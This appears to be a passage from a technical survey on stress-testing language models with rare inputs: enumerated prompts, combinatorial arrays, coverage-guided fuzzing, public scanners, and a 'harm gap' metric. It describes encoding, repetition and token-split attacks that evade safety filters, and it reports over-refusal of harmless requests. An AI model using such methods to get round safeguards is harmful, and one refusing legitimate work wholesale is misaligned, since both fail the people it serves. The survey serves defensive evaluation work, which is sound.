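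Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids this problem by limiting how long each program runs. In round k, it runs every program p of at most k bits for up to 2^(k − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the time allowed. In round 30, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps and a 20-bit program gets 1,024. If no program is the beginning of another, the whole round takes at most 2^k steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes by round 30, after at most about two billion steps across all rounds, even if other programs loop forever.

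This order suits the purpose because programs that are both short and fast come first. The tester then removes duplicate outputs and searches a corpus for those that remain.

The number of steps needed doubles with every bit of program length. The 176-bit line of Python that repeats a word 10,000 times might not finish until about 10⁵³ steps had passed. A purpose-built language could express the same kind of prompt in 25 bits, using 4 for the instruction "repeat", 17 for the token and 4 for the number of doublings, and there are only 33.5 million programs of that length. But the designer of such a language has decided in advance that repetition should be easy to express. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, which hardly matters in theory, but that constant could be hundreds of bits, far more than the 25 used here.

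The method also misses inputs whose content has no short description, such as a harmful request in Base64. A username is another example, unless the language can refer to vocabulary entries by number.

### Composing transformations

These gaps are easier to fill if the tester supplies the content and enumerates only the ways to change and place it. A small grammar might combine a base unit, a sequence of transformations, a length and a position. For example, a program could capitalise a common word, repeat it 1,000 times and put the result after a question. Because the program starts from known text, it can often check the model's answer automatically.

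If each of d steps applies one of m transformations, there are m^d sequences. Ten transformations give 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and 1,000 of three steps. Combining the three-step sequences alone with 20 base units, five lengths and four positions gives 400,000 prompts.

Some combinations of transformations are redundant. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, and Caesar shifts of three and five make a shift of eight in either order. In other cases the order matters. Capitalising a sentence and then encoding it in Base64 produces text that can still be decoded, but capitalising the Base64 string corrupts it. Since different combinations can produce the same prompt, testers should remove duplicates by comparing the finished prompts.

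*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) presents a library of this kind for models that answer questions about pictures. The library degrades the picture in five ways and alters the text of the question in five ways, each at four strengths. Each question therefore has 441 versions: the original, 40 with a single change, and 400 with one change to the picture and one to the text. The 1,500 questions yielded 661,500 inputs, but only 384,069 were distinct, partly because a random typing error sometimes left a short question unchanged.

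The combinations exposed failures that the single changes had missed. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes, but it got 29% of them wrong under at least one combination. Qwen3-VL did the same on 26% of 658 questions. In one case, a slight blur and a few altered letters changed the answer from "black" to "brown" only when combined. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang retested them, so random variation explains few of them.

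Blurred photographs and typing errors are fairly common, and these models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for rarer inputs or larger models. The results do show that testing transformations one at a time can miss a lot.

A grammar can produce only what its author thought to include. The pairs of partial characters that Jang and colleagues found, for example, would hardly occur to anyone who hadn't studied how tokenizers divide bytes.

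### Covering every pair

Software engineers have long had to deal with too many combinations of settings. Their solution, combinatorial testing, is to choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. Suppose a tester wants to vary four factors, each with five levels:

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: repeated unit | Common word | Rare token | Digit | Punctuation mark | Emoji |
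| b: form of the question | Plain | Base64 | ROT13 | Morse code | Look-alike letters |
| c: number of copies | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| d: place of the copies | Before the question | After it | In the middle | On both sides | In an attached file |

There are 5⁴, or 625, combinations, but 25 tests can cover every pair. The tester takes all 25 choices of a and b and sets the other two factors by

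c = a + b (mod 5)

d = a + 2b (mod 5)

where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. Each cell below gives c and d for one test:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| a = 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 0 | 4, 2 | 0, 4 |
| a = 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |
| a = 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 1 |
| a = 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

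This works because any two of the four numbers determine the other two. For example, if c and d are known, then b = d − c and a = 2c − d (mod 5). Any two factors have 25 possible pairs of levels, so each pair appears in exactly one of the 25 tests. A smaller set would miss some pairs, since each test covers only one pair for any two factors.

The array misses most failures that depend on three factors. For example, a rare token (a = 1) appears next to a Base64 question (b = 1) only with 100 copies (c = 2). If the model fails on this pair only with 1,000 copies, all 25 tests will pass. The array covers 100 of the 500 possible triples. The tester can cover all 500 with 125 tests, by using every combination of a, b and c and setting d = a + b + c (mod 5), but these tests would still miss most failures that depend on all four factors.

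Real test plans often include factors with different numbers of levels and combinations that are impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes how testers define valid combinations and lists tools that generate the arrays, such as ACTS and PICT.

Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) points out. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT fits this assumption, since it mainly needed a single-token word and enough copies. But even if the assumption holds, other orders of testing can find failures sooner. Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 combinations per question, and measured what share of the vulnerable questions each one found:

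| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array (average of 64 designs) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models first | 80% | 80% |

Even the best of the 64 arrays did slightly worse than testing the strongest changes first. An array spreads its tests over both mild and strong changes, but the failures were concentrated in particular combinations, many of them strong.

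Testing only the extremes also misses some failures. Qwen2.5-VL failed under a milder combination on 14% of the questions it passed under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, and Qwen3-VL did so on 11%. One reason is that the typing errors in a milder version can fall on different letters than in the strongest one.

Past failures of other models were the best guide, but Wan and Wang estimate that collecting records of them from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 model calls. Such records also cover only the kinds of input that someone has already tried.

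### Searching by the model's internal response

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold.

A fuzzer, which is a program that makes test inputs by random changes, can use coverage to decide which inputs to develop further:

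1. Take an input from a queue and make several altered versions.
2. Run the model on each version and record any failures.
3. Add a version to the queue if it raises coverage, and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

*TensorFuzz* (2018) replaced the neuron count with the distance from an input's activations to the nearest activations of earlier inputs, which it found by approximate search.

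The evidence for language models is recent and mixed. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered versions by replacing synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. With random changes, 1,589 versions caused a classification error. Guiding the search by neuron coverage raised this only to 1,604. Two other measures, which count neurons whose activations fall outside the range seen in training, gave 1,815 and 1,801. All three together gave 2,045, 29% more than random changes. It makes sense that the out-of-range measures helped more, since they detect unfamiliar internal states. The combined search added about four and a half minutes of computation for classification, but over two hours for translation and summarisation.

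Critics argue that coverage mostly favors novel inputs. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier tools found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs, rather than because they reached high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that raising coverage doesn't make a network more robust.

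Ren and colleagues found results that partly support the critics. When they added altered texts to a test set, harmless alterations raised coverage almost as much as ones that caused errors, with a difference of about 0.3 percentage points on average. At the lowest threshold, 5,000 ordinary texts activated every neuron in BERT, an older language model, so more texts could not raise coverage.

Counting pairs of neurons would delay this, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that it can take a very large amount of computation for large models. One layer with 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs, and each pair has four combinations of active and inactive.

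Coverage that rises with harmless inputs is misleading for safety tests. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added ordinary harmless prompts to two sets of harmful ones, and five neuron-level coverage measures rose by an average of 22% on one set and 43% on the other. They propose measuring coverage along only 64 directions in the model's internal state, derived from 100 harmful prompts. With this method, harmless prompts raised coverage on the first set by less than 1%. This is better for testing refusals but might not help with rare inputs. If none of the 100 prompts contains a glitch token or a long repetition, the 64 directions may not capture such an input's effect on the model.

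Signals tied to a known fault are more promising. Attention sinks, for example, come with unusually large activations, so a tester can measure the norm of each token's activations and flag any token after the first whose norm is close to the first token's. In Llama 2 7B, this requires running only the first two of 32 layers. The model's 32,000 tokens form about a billion ordered pairs, and by a rough estimate one modern graphics processor could check them all within a day. However, somebody has to understand the fault first, and a norm that reveals false sinks may give no information about refusals.

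The entropy search by Wu and colleagues needs less prior knowledge but is hard to extend from tokens to strings because each position in a string has its own set of possible replacements.

### Different appearance, same fault

Most test lists group inputs by how they look, with one section for repetition and another for encodings, but models don't necessarily process them in these groups. For example, Yona and colleagues activated Llama 2's sink neurons with mixtures of different tokens, where the tokens in each mixture all depend on the same attention head in the first layer. One head handles mostly beginnings of words, while another handles whole words and bits of code.

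Yona and colleagues traced a fault triggered by repeated words to the part of the model that caused it, then looked for other inputs that would activate that part. They found that some mixtures of only two tokens produce the large activations that otherwise take about 1,000 copies of a word. A tester who thought of the fault as a repetition problem would never try these mixtures.

Models can also fail on similar-looking inputs for different reasons. A list of ten copies makes some small models miscount, and a list of 1,000 can create false sinks. If a tester runs only the short list, the developer may fix the miscounting and leave the false sinks in place.

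Grouping inputs by internal fault requires access to the model's weights, and the groups differ between models. A list based on appearance works with any model, including closed ones, so testers will probably need both.

### What a public scanner tests

Scanners are programs that send a ready-made collection of attacks to a model and check the replies. The open-source scanner garak has two active probes for repetition. The first uses only the words "poem", "company", "book" and "a". A version with 105 words and symbols is off by default.

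The second probe repeats strings chosen to match tokens in a vocabulary. Its defaults are two tokens, 1,024 repetitions, three tests and OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model with a different tokenizer may split the same strings differently, which matters because single-token words and longer phrases behaved differently in the attacks on ChatGPT. The default number of repetitions may also be too low. In Llama 3 8B, for example, false sinks form only after about four times as many.

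These defaults are reasonable for a quick check against a known attack, and users can change them. Passing them mainly shows that a model resists a few familiar prompts. The four words are 0.003% of a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, and developers are most likely to have tested or blocked words like these. garak also has probes for encodings and glitch tokens, but developers can fix the cases on any fixed public list and leave similar ones untouched.

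### When to stop

If a tester runs n random tests and none fails, the true failure rate is probably low, but it needn't be zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% after 300 random tests without a failure, and below about 0.1% after 3,000.

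The bound applies only to the collection the tester sampled at random. If 3,000 random tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary all pass, up to about 128 bad tokens may remain, and an attacker needs only one. The result also doesn't cover pairs of tokens, or the same tokens repeated 1,000 times.

The 25 tests in a covering array aren't random, so the rule doesn't apply to them. If they all pass, no pair of settings always causes a failure, but the tester can't put a limit on the overall failure rate. If 25 of the 625 combinations are instead drawn at random and all pass, the rule limits the number that could still fail to about 70, but the tester can't rule out any pair that the draw missed.

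The result also depends on whether the tester counts failed tests or affected questions. In Wan and Wang's experiment, only about 0.5% of Qwen2.5-VL's combined tests failed, but these failures affected 29% of the questions. A tester who ran 600 random combinations without a failure could claim a failure rate below 0.5%, even though more than a quarter of the questions might still fail in some combination. Random variation in a model's replies can also hide failures. If a model fails on a prompt one time in ten, a single attempt will usually miss the failure.

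When a search finds failures, its recent yield can help researchers decide whether to continue. Of the first 1,000 tokens that Wu and colleagues' search picked, an average of 612 were glitch tokens, compared with 368 of the next 1,000. The yield was falling, but stopping at 2,000 would have left many glitch tokens undiscovered.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, makes this more precise for random tests. It approximates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests reveal 40 kinds of failure, six of which occur only once, that chance is about 6 in 10,000. Like the rule of three, the estimate holds only while the tester keeps generating inputs in the same way.

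*TokTier* (2026), which describes fast tokenizer software, shows how much the choice of generator can matter. The software had passed all of its smaller sets of synthetic tests, but a run of a million mixed inputs exposed a bug within a minute, and six characters were enough to reproduce it. Tests on real text then revealed that parts of the software used outdated character tables and disagreed with the reference tokenizer about roughly 9,700 characters.

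## How can a test tell safety from blanket refusal?

A model that refuses nearly every harmful request in an unusual encoding may have recognised the harm, or it may refuse anything in that encoding. A tester can find out which by sending harmless requests in the same encoding. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 99 of 100 harmful requests and 99 of 100 harmless ones when both were written in look-alike letters. The result on harmful requests alone would be an excellent score on most safety tests.

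### The harm gap

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measures this with the harm gap:

harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of matched harmless requests refused

The gap is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses all harmful requests and no harmless ones has a gap of 1, and a model that refuses both at the same rate has a gap of 0. When the requests were written in plain English, Llama refused 92% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When they were written in look-alike letters, the gap was 0.00.

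Testers have seldom measured how often models refuse harmless requests written in the same form as an attack. In 2023 Wei and colleagues also tried each of their attacks on one harmless question, and Claude v1.3 refused it when the attack involved role play, but one question isn't enough to measure a refusal rate. The harm-gap researchers checked eleven papers on attacks that transform a request and found only one that reported this rate. In that paper, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models wrongly treated up to 16% of the harmless transformed requests as unsafe.

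### Four models, two sets of requests

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, so a model couldn't separate the two sets by topic alone. For the encoded version, they replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, plain | Harmless, encoded | Plain gap | Encoded gap |
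|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

In plain text, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests differ by up to 0.57. With look-alike letters, they differ by at most 0.08, slightly more than chance would usually produce among four identical models. On harmless requests, the largest difference grows from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 with look-alike letters. A test that used only harmful requests in look-alike letters would therefore give Llama and Qwen almost the same score, although Qwen still distinguishes most harmful requests from harmless ones and Llama doesn't distinguish them at all.

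Such a test would be even more misleading for Mistral. Under the encoding, its refusals of harmful requests rise from 38% to 91%, which would look like improved safety, but its refusals of harmless requests rise more, from 1% to 63%.

Differences in comprehension don't explain these results. Three of the models decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well. Tülu 3 decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones, but that difference could explain only a small part of its extra refusals. The fall in the harm gap is statistically clear for every model except Mistral, whose smaller drop could be due to chance.

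The encoding may make a model treat harmful and harmless requests alike, or it may push all refusal rates towards 100%, leaving little room for a difference. The refusal rates for encoded harmful requests are all above 90%, so the data fit both explanations.

### Is it the letters or the template?

The encoded requests differed from the plain ones in their letters and also in having a template, a short introduction identifying the text as encoded. Researchers who test encoded attacks commonly add such a template and then attribute the whole effect to the encoding.

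To separate the two, the researchers also put ordinary, readable requests into the template. The drop in the harm gap from plain text to this template-only condition measures the template's effect, and any further drop measures the letters' effect. They reran all three conditions together, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Harmless requests refused (plain, template only, encoded) |
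|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 10%, 83%, 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 11%, 12%, 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 16%, 46%, 50% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | 1%, 12%, 64% |

The template alone, one ordinary English sentence with no letters changed, made Llama refuse 83% of harmless requests and lose 0.67 of its gap. The template also caused most of the loss in Tülu 3, but it had almost no effect on Qwen, whose loss came from the changed letters. In Mistral the template seems to have widened the gap slightly, though this could be chance.

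This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the template from that of the look-alike letters. The template-only prompts refer to an encoding that isn't there, and a model might react to the mismatch. The researchers also didn't test the letters without the template, so any extra effect from combining the two is counted as an effect of the letters. A full design would test all four combinations of template and letters. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses this kind of design, crossing a prompt's format with its purpose to find out which one a model responds to.

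### A second encoding gives a different answer

The researchers measured seven encodings, but only one other was usable on more than one model. It replaces ordinary letters with Unicode's bold mathematical letters.

| Model | Harmful, look-alike | Harmful, bold | Harmless, look-alike | Harmless, bold | Look-alike gap | Bold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
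| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.09 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.06 | +0.42 | +0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | +0.25 | – |

Mistral couldn't read the bold letters, so we can't tell from its refusals whether it can recognise harm. The other three models could read them, but Llama no longer refused everything, and Qwen's gap was almost as large as in plain text. The loss therefore depends on the combination of model and encoding, and the first result doesn't hold for encodings in general. Nobody has established why the two encodings have different effects.

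Tülu 3's results also show why the harm gap isn't enough by itself. Its gaps are similar, at +0.42 and +0.38, but it fails in opposite ways. It refuses half of the harmless requests written in look-alike letters, but fails to refuse more than half of the harmful requests written in bold letters. The second failure fits mismatched generalization and is the one an attacker wants. A test should therefore report both refusal rates as well as the difference between them.

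The choice of encodings may exaggerate the problem. The researchers excluded encodings whose results depended too much on replies that just repeated the request, and the excluded encodings tended to have larger harm gaps. All four models are also small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Does ordinary safety training help?

Comparing finished models can't show what causes their differences, because their developers used different data and methods. Tülu 3's developers released the model after each stage of post-training, and *Tulu 3* (2024) publishes its recipe. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on 271,409 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

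The harm-gap researchers tested all three versions with look-alike letters:

| After stage | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Plain gap | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless | Encoded gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.00 | 0.45 | +0.55 | 0.99 | 0.79 | +0.20 | 0.35 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.17 | +0.79 | 0.90 | 0.61 | +0.29 | 0.50 |
| RLVR | 0.96 | 0.16 | +0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 | +0.46 | 0.34 |

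From the first stage to the last, the plain gap rose by 0.25 and the encoded gap by 0.26, so the encoded gap stayed about as far below the plain gap. After all three stages, the encoded gap was still smaller than the plain gap after the first.

The improvement in encoded text has a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.38, which excludes zero, and it came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests would have missed it, because refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which looks like a slight loss of safety.

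Preference training produced almost all of the increase in the plain-text gap, while reinforcement learning produced most of the increase in the encoded-text gap. With only 100 requests of each kind, the differences between individual stages are less certain than the overall change.

The researchers at first tested only encoded requests. Refusals of harmless requests fell at each stage, so they concluded that training was fixing the problem with encodings. They withdrew that conclusion after testing plain text, where these refusals had also fallen.

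### Errors by the judge

Another language model, GPT-5 mini, classified every reply to produce these refusal rates. Models often respond to an encoded request by repeating it, and GPT-5 mini's instructions count this as a refusal. When given 1,500 items that contained only encoded text, it classified all of them as refusals.

Two language models from other families checked 200 of its verdicts and mostly agreed with them. But by their labels, 49% to 63% of the replies counted as refusals were repetitions or irrelevant text. "Refusal" in these results therefore often means that the model gave no useful answer, not that it declined to help.

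To limit the problem, the researchers recalculated each harm gap without the repetitions and rejected results that changed too much. Llama's gap for look-alike letters changed by only 0.002. Four of the nine results from the training stages failed this check, all for two other encodings. The conclusion about training is therefore based only on look-alike letters.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder still. The researchers tried a judge, but it labeled 61% to 70% of replies to harmless, plain-text requests as successful attacks, so they published no success rates.

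Other judges also perform poorly on attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with human labels and finds that on average they were only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because it used only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. Still, such errors can inflate the results of attacks that make thousands of random changes to a request, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to err.

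In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same replies. Of 100 replies to encoded requests, the number not counted as refusals ranged from 49 to 100 depending on the grader, because no category fit a garbled attempt at decoding. On another set of 900 replies, one grader agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, even though it labelled none of the replies as compliant and the reference grader labelled 128 as compliant.

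Judges can also miss harm when a reply opens with a refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), all seven safety classifiers tested changed some verdicts to harmless when a refusal phrase was added to the start of a harmful reply.

### Might blanket refusal be right?

A model that can't read a message can't judge whether it is harmful. Few people have a good reason to write English in Cyrillic letters, so refusing such messages might prevent some attacks without much inconvenience to legitimate users. The harm-gap researchers take no position on whether models should refuse them, and argue only that a test should distinguish blanket refusal from recognising harm.

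Refusal is harder to justify when the model can read the text, as Llama could, and harder still when the format is in everyday use, such as Base64.

Security analysts would probably lose the most from blanket refusal, because malicious software often hides its contents. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a tool that prepares software packages for a language model to inspect, and its decoding step was active on 89.1% of files. Analysts already face many refusals in plain text. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of all the requests and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The models refused more often when a request mentioned the student's authorisation.

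Disguised text doesn't always make a model more cautious. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with readable code that resembled malware but fully decoded similar code that had been obfuscated.

Blanket refusal would also affect people who paste text containing decorative letters or stray look-alike characters, often without knowing the characters are there. Telling them that the model can't read the message and asking them to resend it in plain text would be more useful than warning them about harmful content.

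### Controls for a sound test

A test of encoded requests needs several controls:

1. **Matched harmless requests.** Ordinary tasks are too easy a control. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two defences led to refusals of under 1% on standard questions in science, mathematics and code, but raised refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous by 8 and 16 percentage points.
2. **Similar lengths.** The harmful requests in the harm-gap study averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Matching them by length changed the gap by at most 0.024, but a larger mismatch could matter more.
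3. **Plain and template-only versions of both sets.** Separate safety filters need these too. For *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested a filter called WildGuard on letters with added accent marks. It blocked 25% of the encoded harmful requests, but 44% of harmless plain requests in the same template.
4. **A reading check.** The tester asks the model to decode both sets, and doesn't interpret the harm gap if it can't.
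5. **Separate counts for each kind of reply.** Repetitions, garbled decodings and real refusals need their own categories, and people should check a sample of the judge's verdicts.
6. **Separate counts for the filter and the model.** In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 encoded attacks, and the models behind it refused another 34 to 44. When the evaluators let the filter read the original request, which no real attacker would supply, it blocked 98.
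7. **Enough requests, including new ones.** With n requests in each set and refusal rates p and q, the harm gap has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n). For rates of 0.9 and 0.5, that is 0.11 with 100 requests in each set, and halving it takes 400. The harm-gap researchers also chose their thresholds using the same 200 requests on which they reported results, so a repeat should use requests that played no part in designing the test.

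## Does training on synthetic examples close the gaps?

Training on machine-generated examples usually helps with the kind of input the examples contain. It often helps with close variants too, though a difference of a few characters can undo much of the benefit. There is little evidence that it helps with kinds of input that nobody thought to include.

The claim that training on synthetic examples closes the gaps can mean three things, and most experiments test only the easier ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on requests in a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. If the model then handles other requests with that shift, training has fixed the inputs it covered. If it also handles a shift of five, it has generalized within the family. If it handled Base64 or a glitch token, it would have generalized to a new family. A developer who wants protection from all rare inputs that are easy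 to generate needs this last kind of generalization, or a complete list of families to train on.

### What is the right answer?

Before adding synthetic examples, a developer has to decide what the model should output for each one. This is easy when a transformation keeps a text's meaning, because the right answer to the plain version is also right for the transformed version. A program can then produce as many labelled examples as the developer wants.

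A meaningless input has no plain version. In pretraining, the target is always the next token, so a page with 10,000 copies of "word" teaches the model to write "word" again. This prediction is correct but could encourage the loops that developers want to prevent, and OLMo 2's training program ignores such passages. In post-training, developers can choose a more useful response, such as copying a rare token exactly, repeating a word as often as the user asked and then stopping, or asking what the user meant by gibberish. No study seems to have compared these choices.

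Developers can also train a model on strange input without teaching it to write strange output, by counting only the errors in its reply. This matters in the experiments on token splits.

### Training on random splits

The longest-studied form of synthetic coverage varies how the tokenizer splits training text. In 2018 Taku Kudo introduced subword regularization for machine translation. Instead of always using the canonical split, the training program draws a new split at random each time it uses a sentence. Training then maximises

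Σ E[log P(y | x)]

where x and y are random splits of a sentence and its translation, E is the average over those splits, and the sum covers all the sentence pairs. Kudo's method needs a special tokenizer that assigns a probability to each token.

*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) does this with ordinary byte-pair encoding. At every step, the algorithm ignores each available merge with probability p, usually 0.1, and it stops when no merge is left. In the paper's example, the normal process has split the word "unrelated" into "un", "rel" and "ated" at one point. It joins "rel" and "ated" into "related", then joins "un" to that.

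With dropout, the algorithm may stop early. Once the word is split into "un", "rel" and "ated", only one merge is available, so there is a 10% chance that it stays in those three pieces. If that merge happens, there is another 10% chance that the word stops at "un" and "related". Different random choices earlier lead to splits such as "un", "relat" and "ed", or "u", "n", "relate" and "d". Setting p to 0 gives the canonical split, and setting it to 1 gives single letters.

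Provilkov and colleagues split words randomly during training and used the canonical splits afterwards. This raised translation scores by up to 2.3 BLEU points. The benefit on clean text faded as the training data grew, but on noisy text it was still up to 2 points with large datasets. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also concludes that subword regularization makes translation models more robust, based on tests that include misspellings and changes of case. Training on random splits plausibly helps somewhat with misspellings, because a misspelling also breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

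StochasTok, a newer method, starts from the canonical tokens. It replaces a random token with two shorter ones that spell the same string, and repeats this p times the number of tokens in the original text. With p at 0.1, a text of 1,000 tokens grows to at most 1,100. BPE-dropout with the same setting makes sentences about 25% longer, which increases the compute needed for training. StochasTok also works with any tokenizer and keeps the vocabulary unchanged, so developers can use it on a model that is already pretrained.

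In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 50-million-parameter model this way. It then learned to answer questions about the letters in words almost perfectly, while a model pretrained on canonical splits never reached high accuracy. They also trained models to add long numbers. The model trained on numbers split into single digits learned quickly but got almost nothing right when the digits were grouped in other ways. The StochasTok model was nearly perfect with its own splits and three other ways of splitting the numbers.

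This is good evidence of generalization within the family, but Sims and colleagues overstate it a little by calling the other three methods unseen. StochasTok leaves many tokens whole at its usual setting, so the model's training data probably included many canonical splits.

### Random splits and chosen splits

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions about letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94.0% when the text was split into tokens in the canonical way and 64.2% when it was split randomly. Fine-tuning on a wide range of random splits removed this loss. These results are for random splits, but an attacker can look for the worst one.

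The researchers then used the model's own probabilities to search for splits that made a wrong answer more likely. These splits reduced accuracy to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% after the best of the random-split methods, which was still a drop of about 25 percentage points.

Steger and colleagues also found that StochasTok can't produce every split, because it always cuts a token into two pieces that must both be in the vocabulary. If a vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into those three pieces. The researchers designed other methods that can produce every split.

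Models trained with and without these extra splits did about equally well against a weak attack. When the attacker searched more widely or started from a random split, the models trained on the fuller range did better. Sampling the smaller range more evenly made no significant difference. Training on a generator that could not produce some splits therefore left models partly weak on those splits.

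### When to add the examples, and how many

Steger and colleagues also compared random splits in pretraining and in fine-tuning. They used a model with 50 million parameters and tasks such as deleting a letter from a word:

| Splits in pretraining | Splits in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical splits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62% | 7% |
| Random | Canonical | 79% | 21% |
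| Canonical | Random | 68% | 40% |
| Random | Random | 83% | 65% |

Random splits helped in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but using them in fine-tuning helped more under attack. Some of the gain comes from the model getting better at the tasks in general. Still, a developer who adds rare inputs only to pretraining probably can't rely on the benefit lasting through ordinary fine-tuning.

Adding too many synthetic examples makes a model worse at ordinary text. When Steger and colleagues made one split for every two tokens in pretraining, perplexity on split text fell from 475 to 30, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 30 to 53. Part of the rise occurred because the model had also learned to write odd splits, so it gave the canonical tokens less probability. The researchers suggest that later training vary only the input and keep the target canonical.

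The older translation results support this advice. With 16 million sentence pairs, using BPE-dropout on the source sentence alone raised the score from 34.37 to 34.82, while using it on the translation as well lowered the score to 33.66. Fewer splits may also be enough. Sims and colleagues used one split for every ten tokens in a model the same size as Steger and colleagues' and found no loss on standard benchmarks.

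Synthetic examples can cover a small family of inputs without requiring too much data. One hundred 50-token examples for each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would total about 640 million tokens, or 0.004% of its pretraining data. The same examples would be 1.4% of Olmo 3's post-training data, which is still manageable. But one 10-token example for every possible pair of tokens would take 164 billion tokens, more than three times Olmo 3's entire post-training data.

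### Do the benefits spread to other noise?

Steger and colleagues tested the model they had trained on heavily split text on TokSuite, a set of tasks with unusual spellings and formats. They hadn't trained it on these tasks, so the results show whether training on odd splits helps with other odd text.

With canonical splits, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on typing errors that hit a neighbouring key and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings, but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions and from 38% to 27% on abbreviations. Judging by the scores, these subsets had only about 40 questions each, so the individual changes could be partly chance. The test showed no sign of a general gain, at least in such a small model and with so many splits.

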